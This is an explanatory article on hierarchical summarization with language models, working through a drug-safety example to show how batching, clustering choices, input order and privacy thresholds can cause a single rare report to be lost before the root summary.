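# How grouping, tree shape and redundant routing affect unusual evidence in hierarchical summarization

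## What does a summarization tree do, and what does grouping decide?

A summarization tree is a procedure for condensing text that is too long to read at once. A language model summarizes the sources in batches, then summarizes those summaries, and so on until one text remains. A batch is the set of texts that the model summarizes together in a single call. The summary of a batch of original sources is a leaf summary, a step that turns several summaries into one is a merge, and the final text is the root summary.

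Grouping determines which sources share a batch. This hardly matters for content that is common in the collection. If half the sources mention headaches, headaches will probably reach the root under any arrangement. Content found in only one source is easier to lose, because only one leaf summary can carry it upward, and that summary has only a few lines for the whole batch. Few researchers have varied the grouping and measured the effect on such a source, so most conclusions about it rely on related experiments with language models, on simple probability models, or on older work in statistics, sensor networks and group testing (pooling many samples into one test).

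### One tree, from sources to root

Suppose a drug-safety office holds 400 reports on one medicine, each 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). One of them, report R, describes a confirmed liver failure. The office wants a single short summary for readers who will not open the reports.

The office splits the reports into 20 batches of 20. Each batch holds 20,000 tokens, and the model condenses it into a leaf summary of 300 tokens, a compression of about 67 to 1. If the model divided a leaf summary evenly among its reports, each would get 15 tokens, enough for a short clause such as "one patient had confirmed liver failure". The model then merges the 20 leaf summaries, 6,000 tokens in all, into the root summary in one step. If the root summary is also 300 tokens long, an even share for each report is three quarters of a token. An even share would be enough to get R's main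 finding into its leaf summary, but the finding can reach the root only if the model gives it far more than an even share there.

### Why work in stages?

In 2021, language models accepted too little text to summarize a book in one call. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI summarized whole novels with versions of GPT-3 that accepted 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, at a time. The 400 reports would now easily fit in one call. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, and Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models. Batches are still cheaper. OpenAI doubles the input rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so reading the reports costs $8 in one call and about $4 in 20.

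The evidence is mixed on whether models read 400,000 tokens as well as they read 20,000. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The overall score over the full range was 24.3% lower, on average, than the score up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%, and GPT-5.2's score for finding specific items fell from 88 to 47. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), eleven models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, with the largest losses on questions that required combining documents. However, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded puzzles with unsolved distractor problems until the input grew from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, and GPT-5.5 lost a statistically insignificant 2.2 points. None of these tests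 scored open-ended summaries, which Huang and colleagues left out because they considered the available ways of scoring long summaries unreliable.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) reports a closer test, in which five models summarized debates of the European Parliament. When summarizing a debate in a single pass, the models systematically left out speakers from the middle, and instructing them to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarizing each speech separately and then merging the summaries reduced the bias in all five models. However, the paper also cites an earlier comparison by Ravaut and colleagues in which summarizing in stages helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other domain.

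Coding agents show the same tension. In *No Reset* (2026), keeping up to 900,000 tokens of raw history lowered every model's score on one benchmark. On another, shrinking the window to 32,000 tokens forced frequent summarizing and cut accuracy by 2 to 12 points. An operator who chooses a tree accepts losses from repeated compression to avoid those from a long reading. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) points out that a tree also lets readers trace an event in the final summary back to its source passage. Readers can't use this method to find events the summary left out.

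### Who shares a batch?

Hierarchical summarization is older than large language models, but the recursive form described here goes back to the book project. Wu and colleagues cut each book into about 200 consecutive passages of some 600 tokens, then merged 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries at a time until one remained, usually after three levels of merging. Each step compressed the text by a factor of 5 to 10, compared with 67 in the medicine example. The order of the book fixed the grouping, which was a sensible default because a page usually belongs with the pages around it. To get several summaries of each book, the team also moved the cut points at random, and the summaries varied significantly. This is slight, incidental evidence that batch boundaries matter.

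Four hundred separate reports have no such order, so the office needs a grouping rule. The simplest rule is order of arrival, with reports 1 to 20 in the first batch. This rule is not entirely neutral, because a faulty production lot or a television item can set off a wave of similar complaints, and R is then grouped with whatever came in that week.

Grouping by author or user keeps together everything that one doctor, hospital or patient wrote. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this when they gave each speech its own summary. In a second version, they then regrouped the extracted content by kind, with all the positions in one summary and all the proposals in another. One tree can therefore use different grouping rules at different levels.

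To group texts by topic similarity, software converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and puts texts with similar numbers together. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method because merging adjacent passages can miss connections between distant parts of a text. Grouping by similarity can also produce very large clusters, which create a separate risk. *HERCULES* (2025) puts only a sample of a cluster's original items into the summarizing prompt, so R could be left out before summarization begins.

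Random mixing shuffles the reports and deals them into batches, so any particular other report has a 19 in 399 chance, just under 5%, of sharing R's batch. Grouping can help or harm R only if the model's treatment of a text depends on the other texts in its batch. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) examined a different task, deciding from titles and abstracts which studies belong in a literature review. It compared decisions made in random batches of 20, the same size as in the medicine example, with those the same models made on one study at a time. The decisions differed on 1.3 to 14.0% of studies for GPT-5-mini and on 5.6 to 26.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the review. The other texts in the batch may not explain all of the difference, because the two prompts also differed in structure and Hida and colleagues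 did not repeat calls to measure the noise between them.

Stratification assigns reports to batches using a label that the office has before the model reads anything, such as a severity code. If 20 of the 400 reports, including R, are coded "serious", the office can either put each in a different batch or put all 20 in a batch of their own. If a clerk coded R as routine, neither method gives it special treatment.

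### Two ways to be unusual

A topic outlier is a source about a topic that few or no other sources discuss. R is a topic outlier if the other 399 reports concern headaches, sleep and the price of the tablets, and only R mentions the liver. A claim outlier is a source on a common topic that reports something the others do not, or contradicts them. R is a claim outlier if 100 of the reports give liver test results, 99 of those are normal, and R describes a liver failure. R's text can be identical in both cases, because the rest of the collection determines which kind of outlier it is.

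If the office groups reports by topic similarity, the claim-outlier R goes with the liver reports, where its 19 neighbours may all say that the liver is fine. The topic-outlier R has no obvious group, so the software must attach it to a loosely related batch or leave it by itself. Both versions are open to dilution, the weakening or loss of a source's content because many other sources share limited space in the same summary. Dropping the topic outlier leaves the liver out of the summary, while a summary that drops the claim outlier may state that "liver tests were generally normal". That is accurate for 99 reports in 100, but it could lead the office to conclude that it need not look further.

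### What a leaf summary omits

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any later step can do about such a loss. In words: processing a text cannot add information about a question beyond what the text already held. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to language models that pass messages or summaries to one another. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full text, and M a summary that a model produces from C alone. Then

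I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. In a summarization tree the inequality applies at each level. With L for the 20 leaf summaries together and S for the root summary,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; L) ≥ I(Y; S).

Anyone who has C could produce the summary M from it and then apply the same rule as a reader of M. So the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M.

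Suppose, for example, that a collection is equally likely to contain a confirmed liver failure or not, and let Y be whether it does. The full text settles the question, so it carries one bit about Y. Suppose also that the leaf call mentions the liver failure half the time when there is one, never mentions one when there isn't, and that nothing else in the leaf summaries helps to tell the two cases apart. The leaf summaries then carry about 0.31 bits about Y, and neither a better merge prompt nor a stronger model at the root can raise that figure. If the leaf call always drops R, the figure is zero. The model at the root may still write that liver problems are possible, because of what it learned in training about similar medicines, but it would write the same thing if R had never existed.

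The theorem assumes ideal readers, which real models are not. Tran and Kiela note that a model that uses a long input badly is in effect working from a degraded copy of C, and the inequality does not rank that copy against a good summary. The parliamentary result is therefore consistent with the theorem, because a tree can beat a single pass in practice even though it can never hold more information than the full text.

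The theorem also assumes that the later step receives only the summary. If that step can go back to the originals, it may recover what the summary lost, and experiments on other tasks suggest how much this helps. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, split mathematics problems across four model calls. One model, gemma-3-12B, solved 15.0% of the problems when each call after the first received only the previous call's output, and 55.5% when every call also received the original problem. A single call solved 79.5%. In pipelines with one lossy step in the middle, showing the problem again after that step worked better than showing it again before, on all seven models tested. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of agents learn hidden rules and pass on notes of 300 characters. Where the loss was largest, letting each writer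 consult the full record instead of the last note recovered 70 to 82% of the loss without lengthening the notes. Liu's experiments used chains rather than trees, and the agents had to work out the rules themselves, which is harder than repeating a fact from a report.

In a plain tree, where later calls can't return to the original reports, only the leaf calls receive them. The first grouping determines which 19 texts accompany R in its leaf call, and later groupings can only rearrange what the leaf summaries kept. The first grouping therefore matters most, unless the office sends R through several batches. Even after a good first batch, the merge can still drop R. Wu and colleagues found that people rated summaries of whole books well below the output of any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

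They also describe failures caused by context missing from a batch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. Small hints scattered through a book, such as a growing resentment, are even harder to catch because each is too minor to include in its chapter's summary. Medicine reports can contain similar hints. Ten reports that each mention dark urine in passing would form a pattern in one batch, but if they are spread over ten batches, each mention looks trivial and the leaf summaries may all omit it.

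## Why does an unusual source drop out of a batch summary?

One leaf call summarizes Report R together with 19 other reports, and the summary cannot hold everything in all 20. Whether it includes the liver failure described in R depends on how the model selects what to keep.

### Room for five points

Suppose the leaf summary has room for five points and the batch contains six. Seven reports mention headaches, five nausea, four poor sleep and three dizziness, and two mention the price of the tablets. Only R mentions liver failure.

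If the model ranks points by how many reports support them, liver failure comes sixth and the summary omits it. Under this rule, R drops out whenever five other points each have at least two supporting reports, however serious R's content is. If only four points have that much support, the summary includes R's point only if the model picks it over every other point that appears in a single report.

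If the model ranks points by importance instead, R easily stays in the summary. The number of headaches no longer matters, and R would be dropped only if five other points were more important than a liver failure.

A mixture of the two rules can go either way. Let s be a point's support, as a share of the highest count in the batch (here seven), let i be its importance from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight that the model puts on importance:

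score = (1 − w) × s + w × i

Say that liver failure has an importance of 1 and the price 0.1, the lowest of the six. R gets in once it overtakes the price:

(1 − w) × 1/7 + w × 1 > (1 − w) × 2/7 + w × 0.1

This holds when w is above about 0.14, so even a small weight on importance keeps R in the summary. But if R describes the case in dry laboratory terms and the model rates its importance at only 0.3, w has to exceed 0.42. Whether the summary includes the same event from the same batch may then depend on how the doctor wrote it up.

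Counting is often a reasonable rule. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (2025) examined user feedback on an online service with a billion users and found that more severe faults generally drew more feedback. But very few users reported some critical faults, such as system crashes, while one issue of the lowest severity drew up to 10,500 feedback items.

### Which rule do language models follow?

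Real models appear to mix the two. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models treat as important by limiting summary length. Thirteen models summarized texts, including 200 abstracts of clinical trials, in 10 to 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions each summary could still answer. Only 26% of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, but when an abstract did, the summaries covered the topic consistently, despite its rarity across the literature.

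That is encouraging for R, with two reservations. Each summary covered a single abstract, so sources did not compete for space. The models' priorities were consistent from run to run, but they matched those of human experts only weakly.

The wording of the prompt can affect how closely a summary reflects the mix of opinions in its sources. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, gave five models sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews, some split evenly between two views and some split 75 to 25. They compared a prompt that requested only a summary with one that told the model to count how many texts held each view and then reflect those counts in its summary. They measured how far the mix of opinions in a summary departed from the mix in its sources, so lower scores were better. Counting first improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.0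 to 33.9. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) suggests that such differences may arise because smaller models do not manage the counting step reliably.

An accurate count helps a minority of 25% but probably doesn't help R. R is one report in 20, so its proportional share of a five-point summary is a quarter of a point, and a model that followed the counts faithfully would leave it out. A prompt that improves fair representation may therefore make a rare warning less likely to survive.

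Another option is to select the content with a separate algorithm instead of a prompt. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, had a language model break ten news articles about one event into short key points. A statistical method called a determinantal point process then picked a set of points that differed from one another, and the model wrote the summary from that set. The share of test questions that could be answered correctly from the summary was 59% for Claude 3 Sonnet, up from 48% with a single prompt that did everything, and 58% for GPT-4o, up from 55%. GPT-4o reached only 54% when it received all the key points with no selection step, so its gain did not come from the shorter input alone.

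In the medicine example, this method would treat the seven headache reports as near-copies and would probably pick R, because nothing else in the batch resembles it. The method would be just as likely to pick a lone complaint about the colour of the box.

### A thousand opinions in one summary

The experiments described so far used a few dozen sources at most. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured dilution on a larger scale with a data set called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected written opinions from 300 people in the United States on each of ten questions, which covered topics such as tipping and refugee policy. Five models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on three other qualities.

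The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that scores any pair of opinion and summary from 0 to 1. They used it to compare 18 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5. The models' average scores across all four qualities ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

For a case study of minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about US tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They gave each model all 1,000 opinions on a question at once and asked for "an overall summary", with any statistics as percentages. The prompt had no instructions about rare views, so the model had to choose its own rule, and if anything the wording favoured counting.

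To find outliers, the researchers converted the opinions to numbers, as in grouping by topic similarity, and treated each opinion as a point in space. They then compared how crowded the space was around each opinion and around its 20 nearest neighbours. Let N(x) be the 20 nearest neighbours of opinion x, d(x, y) the distance between two opinions, and D(y) the distance from y to its own 20th neighbour. Then

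density(x) = 1 ÷ the average, over y in N(x), of max{d(x, y), D(y)}

outlier factor(x) = the average, over y in N(x), of density(y) ÷ density(x)

A factor near 1 means that x's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A factor of 2 means that its neighbours' surroundings are, on average, twice as dense as its own. The researchers treated roughly the top tenth of opinions as outliers, which gave 108 on tariffs. One of these argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. An outlier on the AI question came from a person who used AI to grow a culture for fermenting kombucha. The researchers searched within each stance on tariffs separately, so they found unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions.

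Outliers scored on average 0.03 lower than other opinions for representativeness on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random subsets of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gap. When the researchers repeated the comparison on all ten original questions with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random subsets. Every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040.

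Participants in the case study had also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Those who answered yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. They overlapped by less than 10% with the people whose opinions the software had flagged. Many of those who answered yes expressed fairly ordinary views with a lot of hesitation, which the researchers think makes an opinion easier to overlook. R could be overlooked for the same reason if its author wrote that the liver failure was "possibly related" to the medicine.

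A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 means that outliers lost about a quarter to a third of a step on the five-step rating scale, since one step corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale. That average could come from very different outcomes. The summaries may have represented every outlier slightly less well, or they may have omitted more of the outliers completely and treated the rest like everyone else. If complete omission lowers an opinion's score by 0.4, for example, omitting an extra one in ten outliers would produce the gap of 0.04. The second case is much worse for an office worried about a single report.

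DeliberationJudge can't show which of these happened. Its representativeness scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, which is modest but higher than the 0.37 for GPT-5 with five worked examples. On two new topics the correlation fell to 0.20. Random errors largely cancel out over a hundred opinions, so the judge is useful for comparing groups, but it can't reliably show whether a particular opinion reached a summary. The random subsets also don't rule out that the judge gives unusual opinions low scores even when the summary includes them, since most of the opinions in its training data were presumably more ordinary.

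### Rare items in long legal files

An unusual opinion in a public consultation may not be important, but a court settlement usually is, because it can decide how a case ends. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarizing the court documents of 100 civil rights cases, with about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens per case. It compared their summaries with ones by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 kinds of information. The prompt included the checklist's definitions, which explicitly identified settlements as relevant.

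The main failure was omission. In the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12, about 67% of the checklist information matched the experts' summaries, but the model covered only 55% of what the experts had included. Between the shortest and the longest files, its coverage (recall) fell from 64% to 48%, while the share that matched (precision) rose from 63% to 68%. Dilution should produce this pattern, in which the model leaves more out but is no less accurate in what it includes. Length limits probably contributed. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,340 words on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 560.

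The summaries lost mainly rare items. The five best models scored above 0.6 out of 1 on basic facts such as filing dates and judges' names, but below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and court-ordered monitoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on filing dates and between 0 and 0.12 on its three weakest settlement items. Settlement terms appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the file, while the parties' names recurred throughout. Naming the important items in the prompt therefore does not guarantee that the summary includes them.

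Dou and colleagues then had models read each file in chunks of 16,000 tokens, look for one checklist item at a time and carry a running list from chunk to chunk. Recall was 28.2 percentage points higher on average than in the five best models' summaries. It was 36.6 points higher for settlements and 45.9 for related cases. Evidently, models could recognize much of the information missing from the summaries when they searched a small piece of the file for it.

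Smaller batches alone would produce a smaller gain in a summarization tree, because the running list did not have to fit into a short summary. The method also carried wrong entries from one chunk to the next, and the models filled in many items that the experts had left blank. The best chunk-by-chunk run scored 38.8 overall, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 searching the whole file for each item.

### Does the order within a batch matter?

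Since the rare items in the legal files also tended to come late, some of the loss may be due to position. The evidence on how much position matters in summaries is mixed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tracked the average representativeness score by position in lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, and found no consistent rise or fall. But in Cunningham and colleagues' study of parliamentary debates, speaking order strongly affected most models.

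The different ways of scoring may explain much of this. In the parliamentary study, a speech counted as represented only if the summary credited its content to the right speaker. DeliberationJudge compared each opinion with the whole summary, regardless of who had expressed it. If the 12th and the 600th participants hold the same view, the summary can represent both even if the model overlooked the second. An average over a thousand partly interchangeable opinions could therefore look flat even if the model handled the middle of the list badly. No other source in the batch says what R says, so the flat curve is little evidence that R would be represented if it were in the middle.

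Item length may also matter. Participants wrote short comments, while a speech contains several arguments that the summary has to condense. Other tests with longer items also found order effects. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and position accounted for about 4 to 7% of the variation in this similarity. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

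The effect of position also differs between models. In the news experiments of Padmakumar and colleagues, GPT-4o covered the first articles best, while Llama 3.1 covered the last ones best. GPT-5 showed the weakest order effect in the parliamentary study, and the DeliberationBank order test used only two models, one of them the smaller GPT-5-mini. Testing Claude or Llama models on the same comments might have produced a different result.

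Newer models have little trouble finding a relevant document wherever it appears in the input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed one document containing the answer to a question among 19 others. In English, moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. But the models in this test had a question to guide their search, which they lack when asked for a summary.

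At 1,000 tokens each, the drug-safety reports are closer in length to news articles than to short comments, so their order within a batch may affect which ones the summary includes. Shuffling each batch could still put R in a position where it is more likely to be left out, but it would stop reports from the same clinic or week from landing there every time.

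## What happens to an outlier when similar sources are grouped together?

Many pipelines use similarity to choose which reports share R's leaf call. What happens to R then depends on how the software measures similarity and how the grouping algorithm handles a text with no near neighbours.

### From texts to distances

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Software can treat the list as the coordinates of a point and measure how far apart any two texts are. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. The system's embedding model produces 768 numbers per text.

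The individual numbers in a real embedding rarely have a plain meaning, so this example uses a made-up embedding with three meaningful numbers. The first is how much a report concerns the liver, the second is how much it concerns the kidneys, and the third is how bad the outcome was. A report of a normal liver test is (1, 0, 0), R is (1, 0, 0.8), and a report of kidney failure is (0, 1, 0.8). R lies 0.8 from the normal liver test and 1.41 from the kidney failure, so software would group it with the normal test. If the third number were tripled in every report, R would lie 2.4 from the normal test and still 1.41 from the kidney failure, so software would group it with organ failures instead.

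Opposed claims therefore end up close together whenever the topic accounts for most of the distance. "Liver tests were normal" and "liver tests were not normal" differ by one word, and the embedding has to give that word a lot of weight to place the sentences far apart. Embedding models may differ in how much weight they give it, so the office should check the one it uses. It could compare the average distance within 20 pairs of liver reports that agree with the average within 20 pairs that disagree. If the averages are about the same, grouping by similarity can't separate R from the reports that contradict it. The researchers who looked for outliers among opinions on tariffs searched within each stance separately, so they didn't need to use distance to separate supporters from opponents.

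The office can also change which text it embeds. A 1,000-token report covers the patient's age, the dose, other medicines and perhaps several symptoms, and its embedding blends them all. Clio instead has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, in at most two sentences, and embeds the answer. Tamkin and colleagues note that the question affects which conversations end up close together. If the office asked "What happened to the patient?", R's answer might be more like the answers for other serious cases than the answers for normal liver tests.

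This adds another step that can lose content. When the Clio team checked 200 of these short summaries by hand, 96% were accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is weak evidence that it would also keep a report of liver failure.

### What the algorithms do with a report that fits nowhere

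K-means is the simplest common method. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every report ends up in a cluster, however far it is from that cluster's centre.

R could still get a cluster to itself, but k-means has little reason to give it one. The algorithm tries to make the following total small:

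J = the sum, over all reports, of (distance from the report to its centre)²

Suppose R lies at distance D from the average of the n other reports in its cluster. Including R raises J by n/(n+1) × D², which is 0.95D² when n is 19. Suppose also that 100 headache reports form two halves of 50, whose averages are a distance d apart. Giving each half its own centre lowers J by

(50 × 50)/(50 + 50) × d² = 25d²

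Placing a spare centre on R lowers J the most only if 0.95D² is greater than 25d², so D must be more than about 5.1 times d. A slight difference among 100 headache reports can therefore outweigh a large difference in one report. In practice, k-means doesn't always find the lowest J, so the starting positions of the centres also affect the result.

HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, can leave points out of its clusters. It first estimates how crowded each point's surroundings are by measuring the distance to its nearest neighbours. It then links points that are close together in crowded areas and gradually tightens the definition of "close", so that large groups break into smaller ones. A group counts as a cluster only if it contains a minimum number of points, and the algorithm keeps the clusters that hold together over the widest range of definitions. It labels the remaining points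 as noise. If the minimum is five, neither a lone report nor a group of four reports about the same rare injury can form a cluster.

The noise label depends heavily on the settings. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), a study of how people oversee AI agents that handle private information, grouped its participants by behaviour with a density-based method. With minimum cluster sizes of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the number of participants labelled as noise was 28, 14, 4, 26 and 55. Changing the setting that defines a crowded area raised the number from 4 to 41, although the researchers saw no significant change in the clusters themselves. A pipeline that discards noise could therefore keep R under one reasonable setting and lose it under another.

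Agglomerative clustering starts with each of the 400 reports in its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats. A report far from all others stays alone until most of the closer pairs have merged. If the office stops the process at a fixed distance, R can end up in its own cluster. But this depends on how "closest" is defined. Ward's method, a popular version, merges the two clusters whose merger raises J the least. Adding R to a cluster of 19 raises J by 0.95D², while joining the two halves of the headache reports raises it by 25d², so Ward's method may absorb R early for the same reason that k-means does.

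Tamkin and colleagues use k-means for Clio's basic clusters because they see conversations as a continuous spread rather than well-separated groups. They tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative methods to arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, but got better results by having Claude propose the higher levels. They warn that their embedding model and k-means can group rare, outlying topics badly.

### The two versions of R

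K-means will probably put the topic outlier in a loosely related group, such as the nausea reports. The leaf call then receives 19 reports about nausea and one about something else, and R depends on whether the model weighs a report's importance as well as how many reports share its topic.

If the algorithm leaves R in a cluster of its own, R loses the least detail at the lowest level, because a 300-token leaf summary of one 1,000-token report has room for the diagnosis, the dose and the test results. How much of that detail remains after the merge depends on how much space the merged summary gives to a summary of one report alongside summaries that each cover 20 or more.

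If HDBSCAN labels R as noise, the pipeline may drop it before any model summarizes it, or batch it with other reports that fit nowhere. In a batch of 20 unrelated reports, each point appears in only one report, so frequent complaints can't push R out. Choosing five of the 20 points at random would give R a one in four chance of inclusion, and a summarizer that gives any weight to importance should rank a liver failure well above a complaint about the box.

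If the embedding mostly reflects topic, all three algorithms group the claim outlier, R, with the normal liver reports. The office has to split that cluster of 100 into batches of 20, so R's leaf call also contains 19 normal reports.

The main danger there is that the model writes "liver tests were generally normal", with only the word "generally" to account for R. Lack of space may be a smaller problem. If the 19 reports contain little beyond "liver tests normal", they take up one point in the summary and leave four for other things. The model also receives R together with the reports it contradicts, so it could write that one patient in 20 had liver failure.

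Dividing the cluster by similarity could help, depending on how the software does it. RAPTOR, the tree-building method of Sarthi and colleagues, clusters the texts again when a cluster is too long for the summarizing model. Because 100 liver reports share a topic, other differences, such as the outcome, have more influence on the second round. R might then become an outlier within the liver group and be summarized separately, but it could just as well be grouped by the patient's age or the clinic's writing style.

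### Designs that remove rare items

Some pipelines deliberately discard small groups. Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts, because a description of a few people's conversations could reveal who they are. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without these minimums and restricts the results to a small number of authorized staff.

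A rare item that lands in a large Clio cluster can also drop out of the description. Claude writes each cluster's name and summary from 50 randomly chosen members and, for contrast, 50 nearby items from outside the cluster. In a cluster of 100, the size assumed in Clio's cost estimates, each member has an even chance of being sampled. Claude is then instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the statements "rather than reflecting only one or two". This is sensible for labelling a group, but following the instruction means ignoring an item like R.

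Clio's accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens. In one test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct one of 20 broad categories. Those categories averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so a system could lose every one-off conversation and still score well.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a stricter privacy rule. It sorts about 2,000 records into 10 clusters, adds random noise to each cluster's size, and publishes nothing about a cluster whose noisy size is below 50. A cluster containing only one record would need noise of at least +49 to pass. The probability of that is

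e^(−49ε) ÷ (1 + e^(−ε))

where ε is the privacy setting, and a smaller ε means more noise. Even with ε at 0.1, which is strong privacy and therefore a lot of noise, the chance is only about 0.4%.

The method aims at differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any published result. But the drug-safety office wants its summary to change noticeably when R is added. It may also have to protect the patient in R, whom a detailed description could identify. One way to deal with that conflict is Anthropic's approach for safety work, which lets a few authorized people see unfiltered results.

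*HERCULES*, the k-means program whose prompts contain only a sample of each cluster, lets the user choose between a random sample and the items closest to the centre. Suppose R is in a cluster of 60 and the prompt has room for 10 reports. A random sample includes R one time in six. The closest-to-centre option always leaves R out if R lies at the edge of the cluster, as outliers usually do, although it does give a clearer description of the typical member.

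Two other HERCULES options affect outliers. One runs k-means, keeps only the points closest to each centre, recomputes the centres from those points, and then reassigns every point. This reduces the influence of outliers on the centres, although each outlier still belongs to a cluster. The other option groups clusters at higher levels using the descriptions that the model wrote for the lower ones. If the description of R's cluster doesn't mention R, R has no effect on how that cluster is grouped at the next level. In direct mode, the default, which averages the original embeddings, R would at least shift the cluster's position slightly.

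### Carrying outliers forward

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) is designed to keep minority claims and disagreements. A model first reads every document and extracts claims, each one or two sentences long, that bear on a set of research questions. The software then embeds the claims and groups them with HDBSCAN. An unusual sentence therefore gets its own embedding and isn't blended with the rest of its document. For R, "the patient had confirmed liver failure" would become a separate item. But if the research questions were only about headaches and sleep, the model might not extract that sentence.

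ReadingMachine keeps the claims that HDBSCAN labels as noise. It divides them by similarity into batches, which are smaller than those from ordinary clusters because their contents vary more. A model summarizes all the batches, and another model call uses the summaries to list themes. The list includes an "Other" category for minority claims that don't justify a theme and, if sources make incompatible claims, a "Conflicts" category. Morrissey added "Conflicts" because language models tend to obscure disagreement when they summarize. In the medicine example, the topic outlier would fit in "Other" and the claim outlier in "Conflicts".

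The program then goes back to the original claims, assigns each to one or more themes, and summarizes each theme from its claims. Another call compares each theme's claims with its summary and lists any the summary omits, which Morrissey calls orphans. The program inserts the orphans, revises the themes, and repeats these steps until the themes are stable.

The trial run covered 152 documents on industrial policy and about 17,750 extracted claims. Each of its five rounds produced between 14,008 and 15,657 orphans. These counts overstate the loss, because Morrissey made the check deliberately strict, and a summary could absorb a claim into a broader statement without repeating it. A claim assigned to two themes could also count as an orphan twice. Even so, the counts suggest that keeping outliers through the clustering stage does little good if the summary leaves them out and nothing checks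 for omissions.

When the model rewrote the themes to reinsert the orphans, about a third of the citations disappeared, and Morrissey had to add a separate repair step. The final text cited 137 of the 152 documents. Morrissey thinks that most of the underlying claims survived without their citations, but has not tested this. The run took about 14 hours and cost about $300. Morrissey ran the method only once, and staff at the charity Oxfam America reviewed it informally, so the run demonstrates how the method works but doesn't establish how many outliers it saves.

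### Does grouping by similarity work better than grouping by order?

Several teams have compared grouping by similarity with grouping by order of appearance, but they scored answers to questions about long texts. None counted how many outliers reached a root summary. The systems also searched their trees and could return original passages along with summaries or instead of them. A system could therefore answer correctly from a fact missing from every summary, which a reader who sees only the root cannot do.

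The oldest of these comparisons comes from Sarthi and colleagues, whose system, RAPTOR, cuts a text into pieces of about 100 tokens, embeds them, groups them by similarity, summarizes each group, embeds the summaries and repeats the cycle. Its clusters can overlap, so one piece may contribute to several summaries. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about articles and stories of roughly 5,000 tokens, RAPTOR scored 56.6%. With a tree that instead summarized seven neighbouring pieces at a time, close to RAPTOR's average cluster size, the score was 55.8%. The difference is 8 questions in 1,000, which Sarthi and colleagues call a clear improvement, though they give no margin of error.

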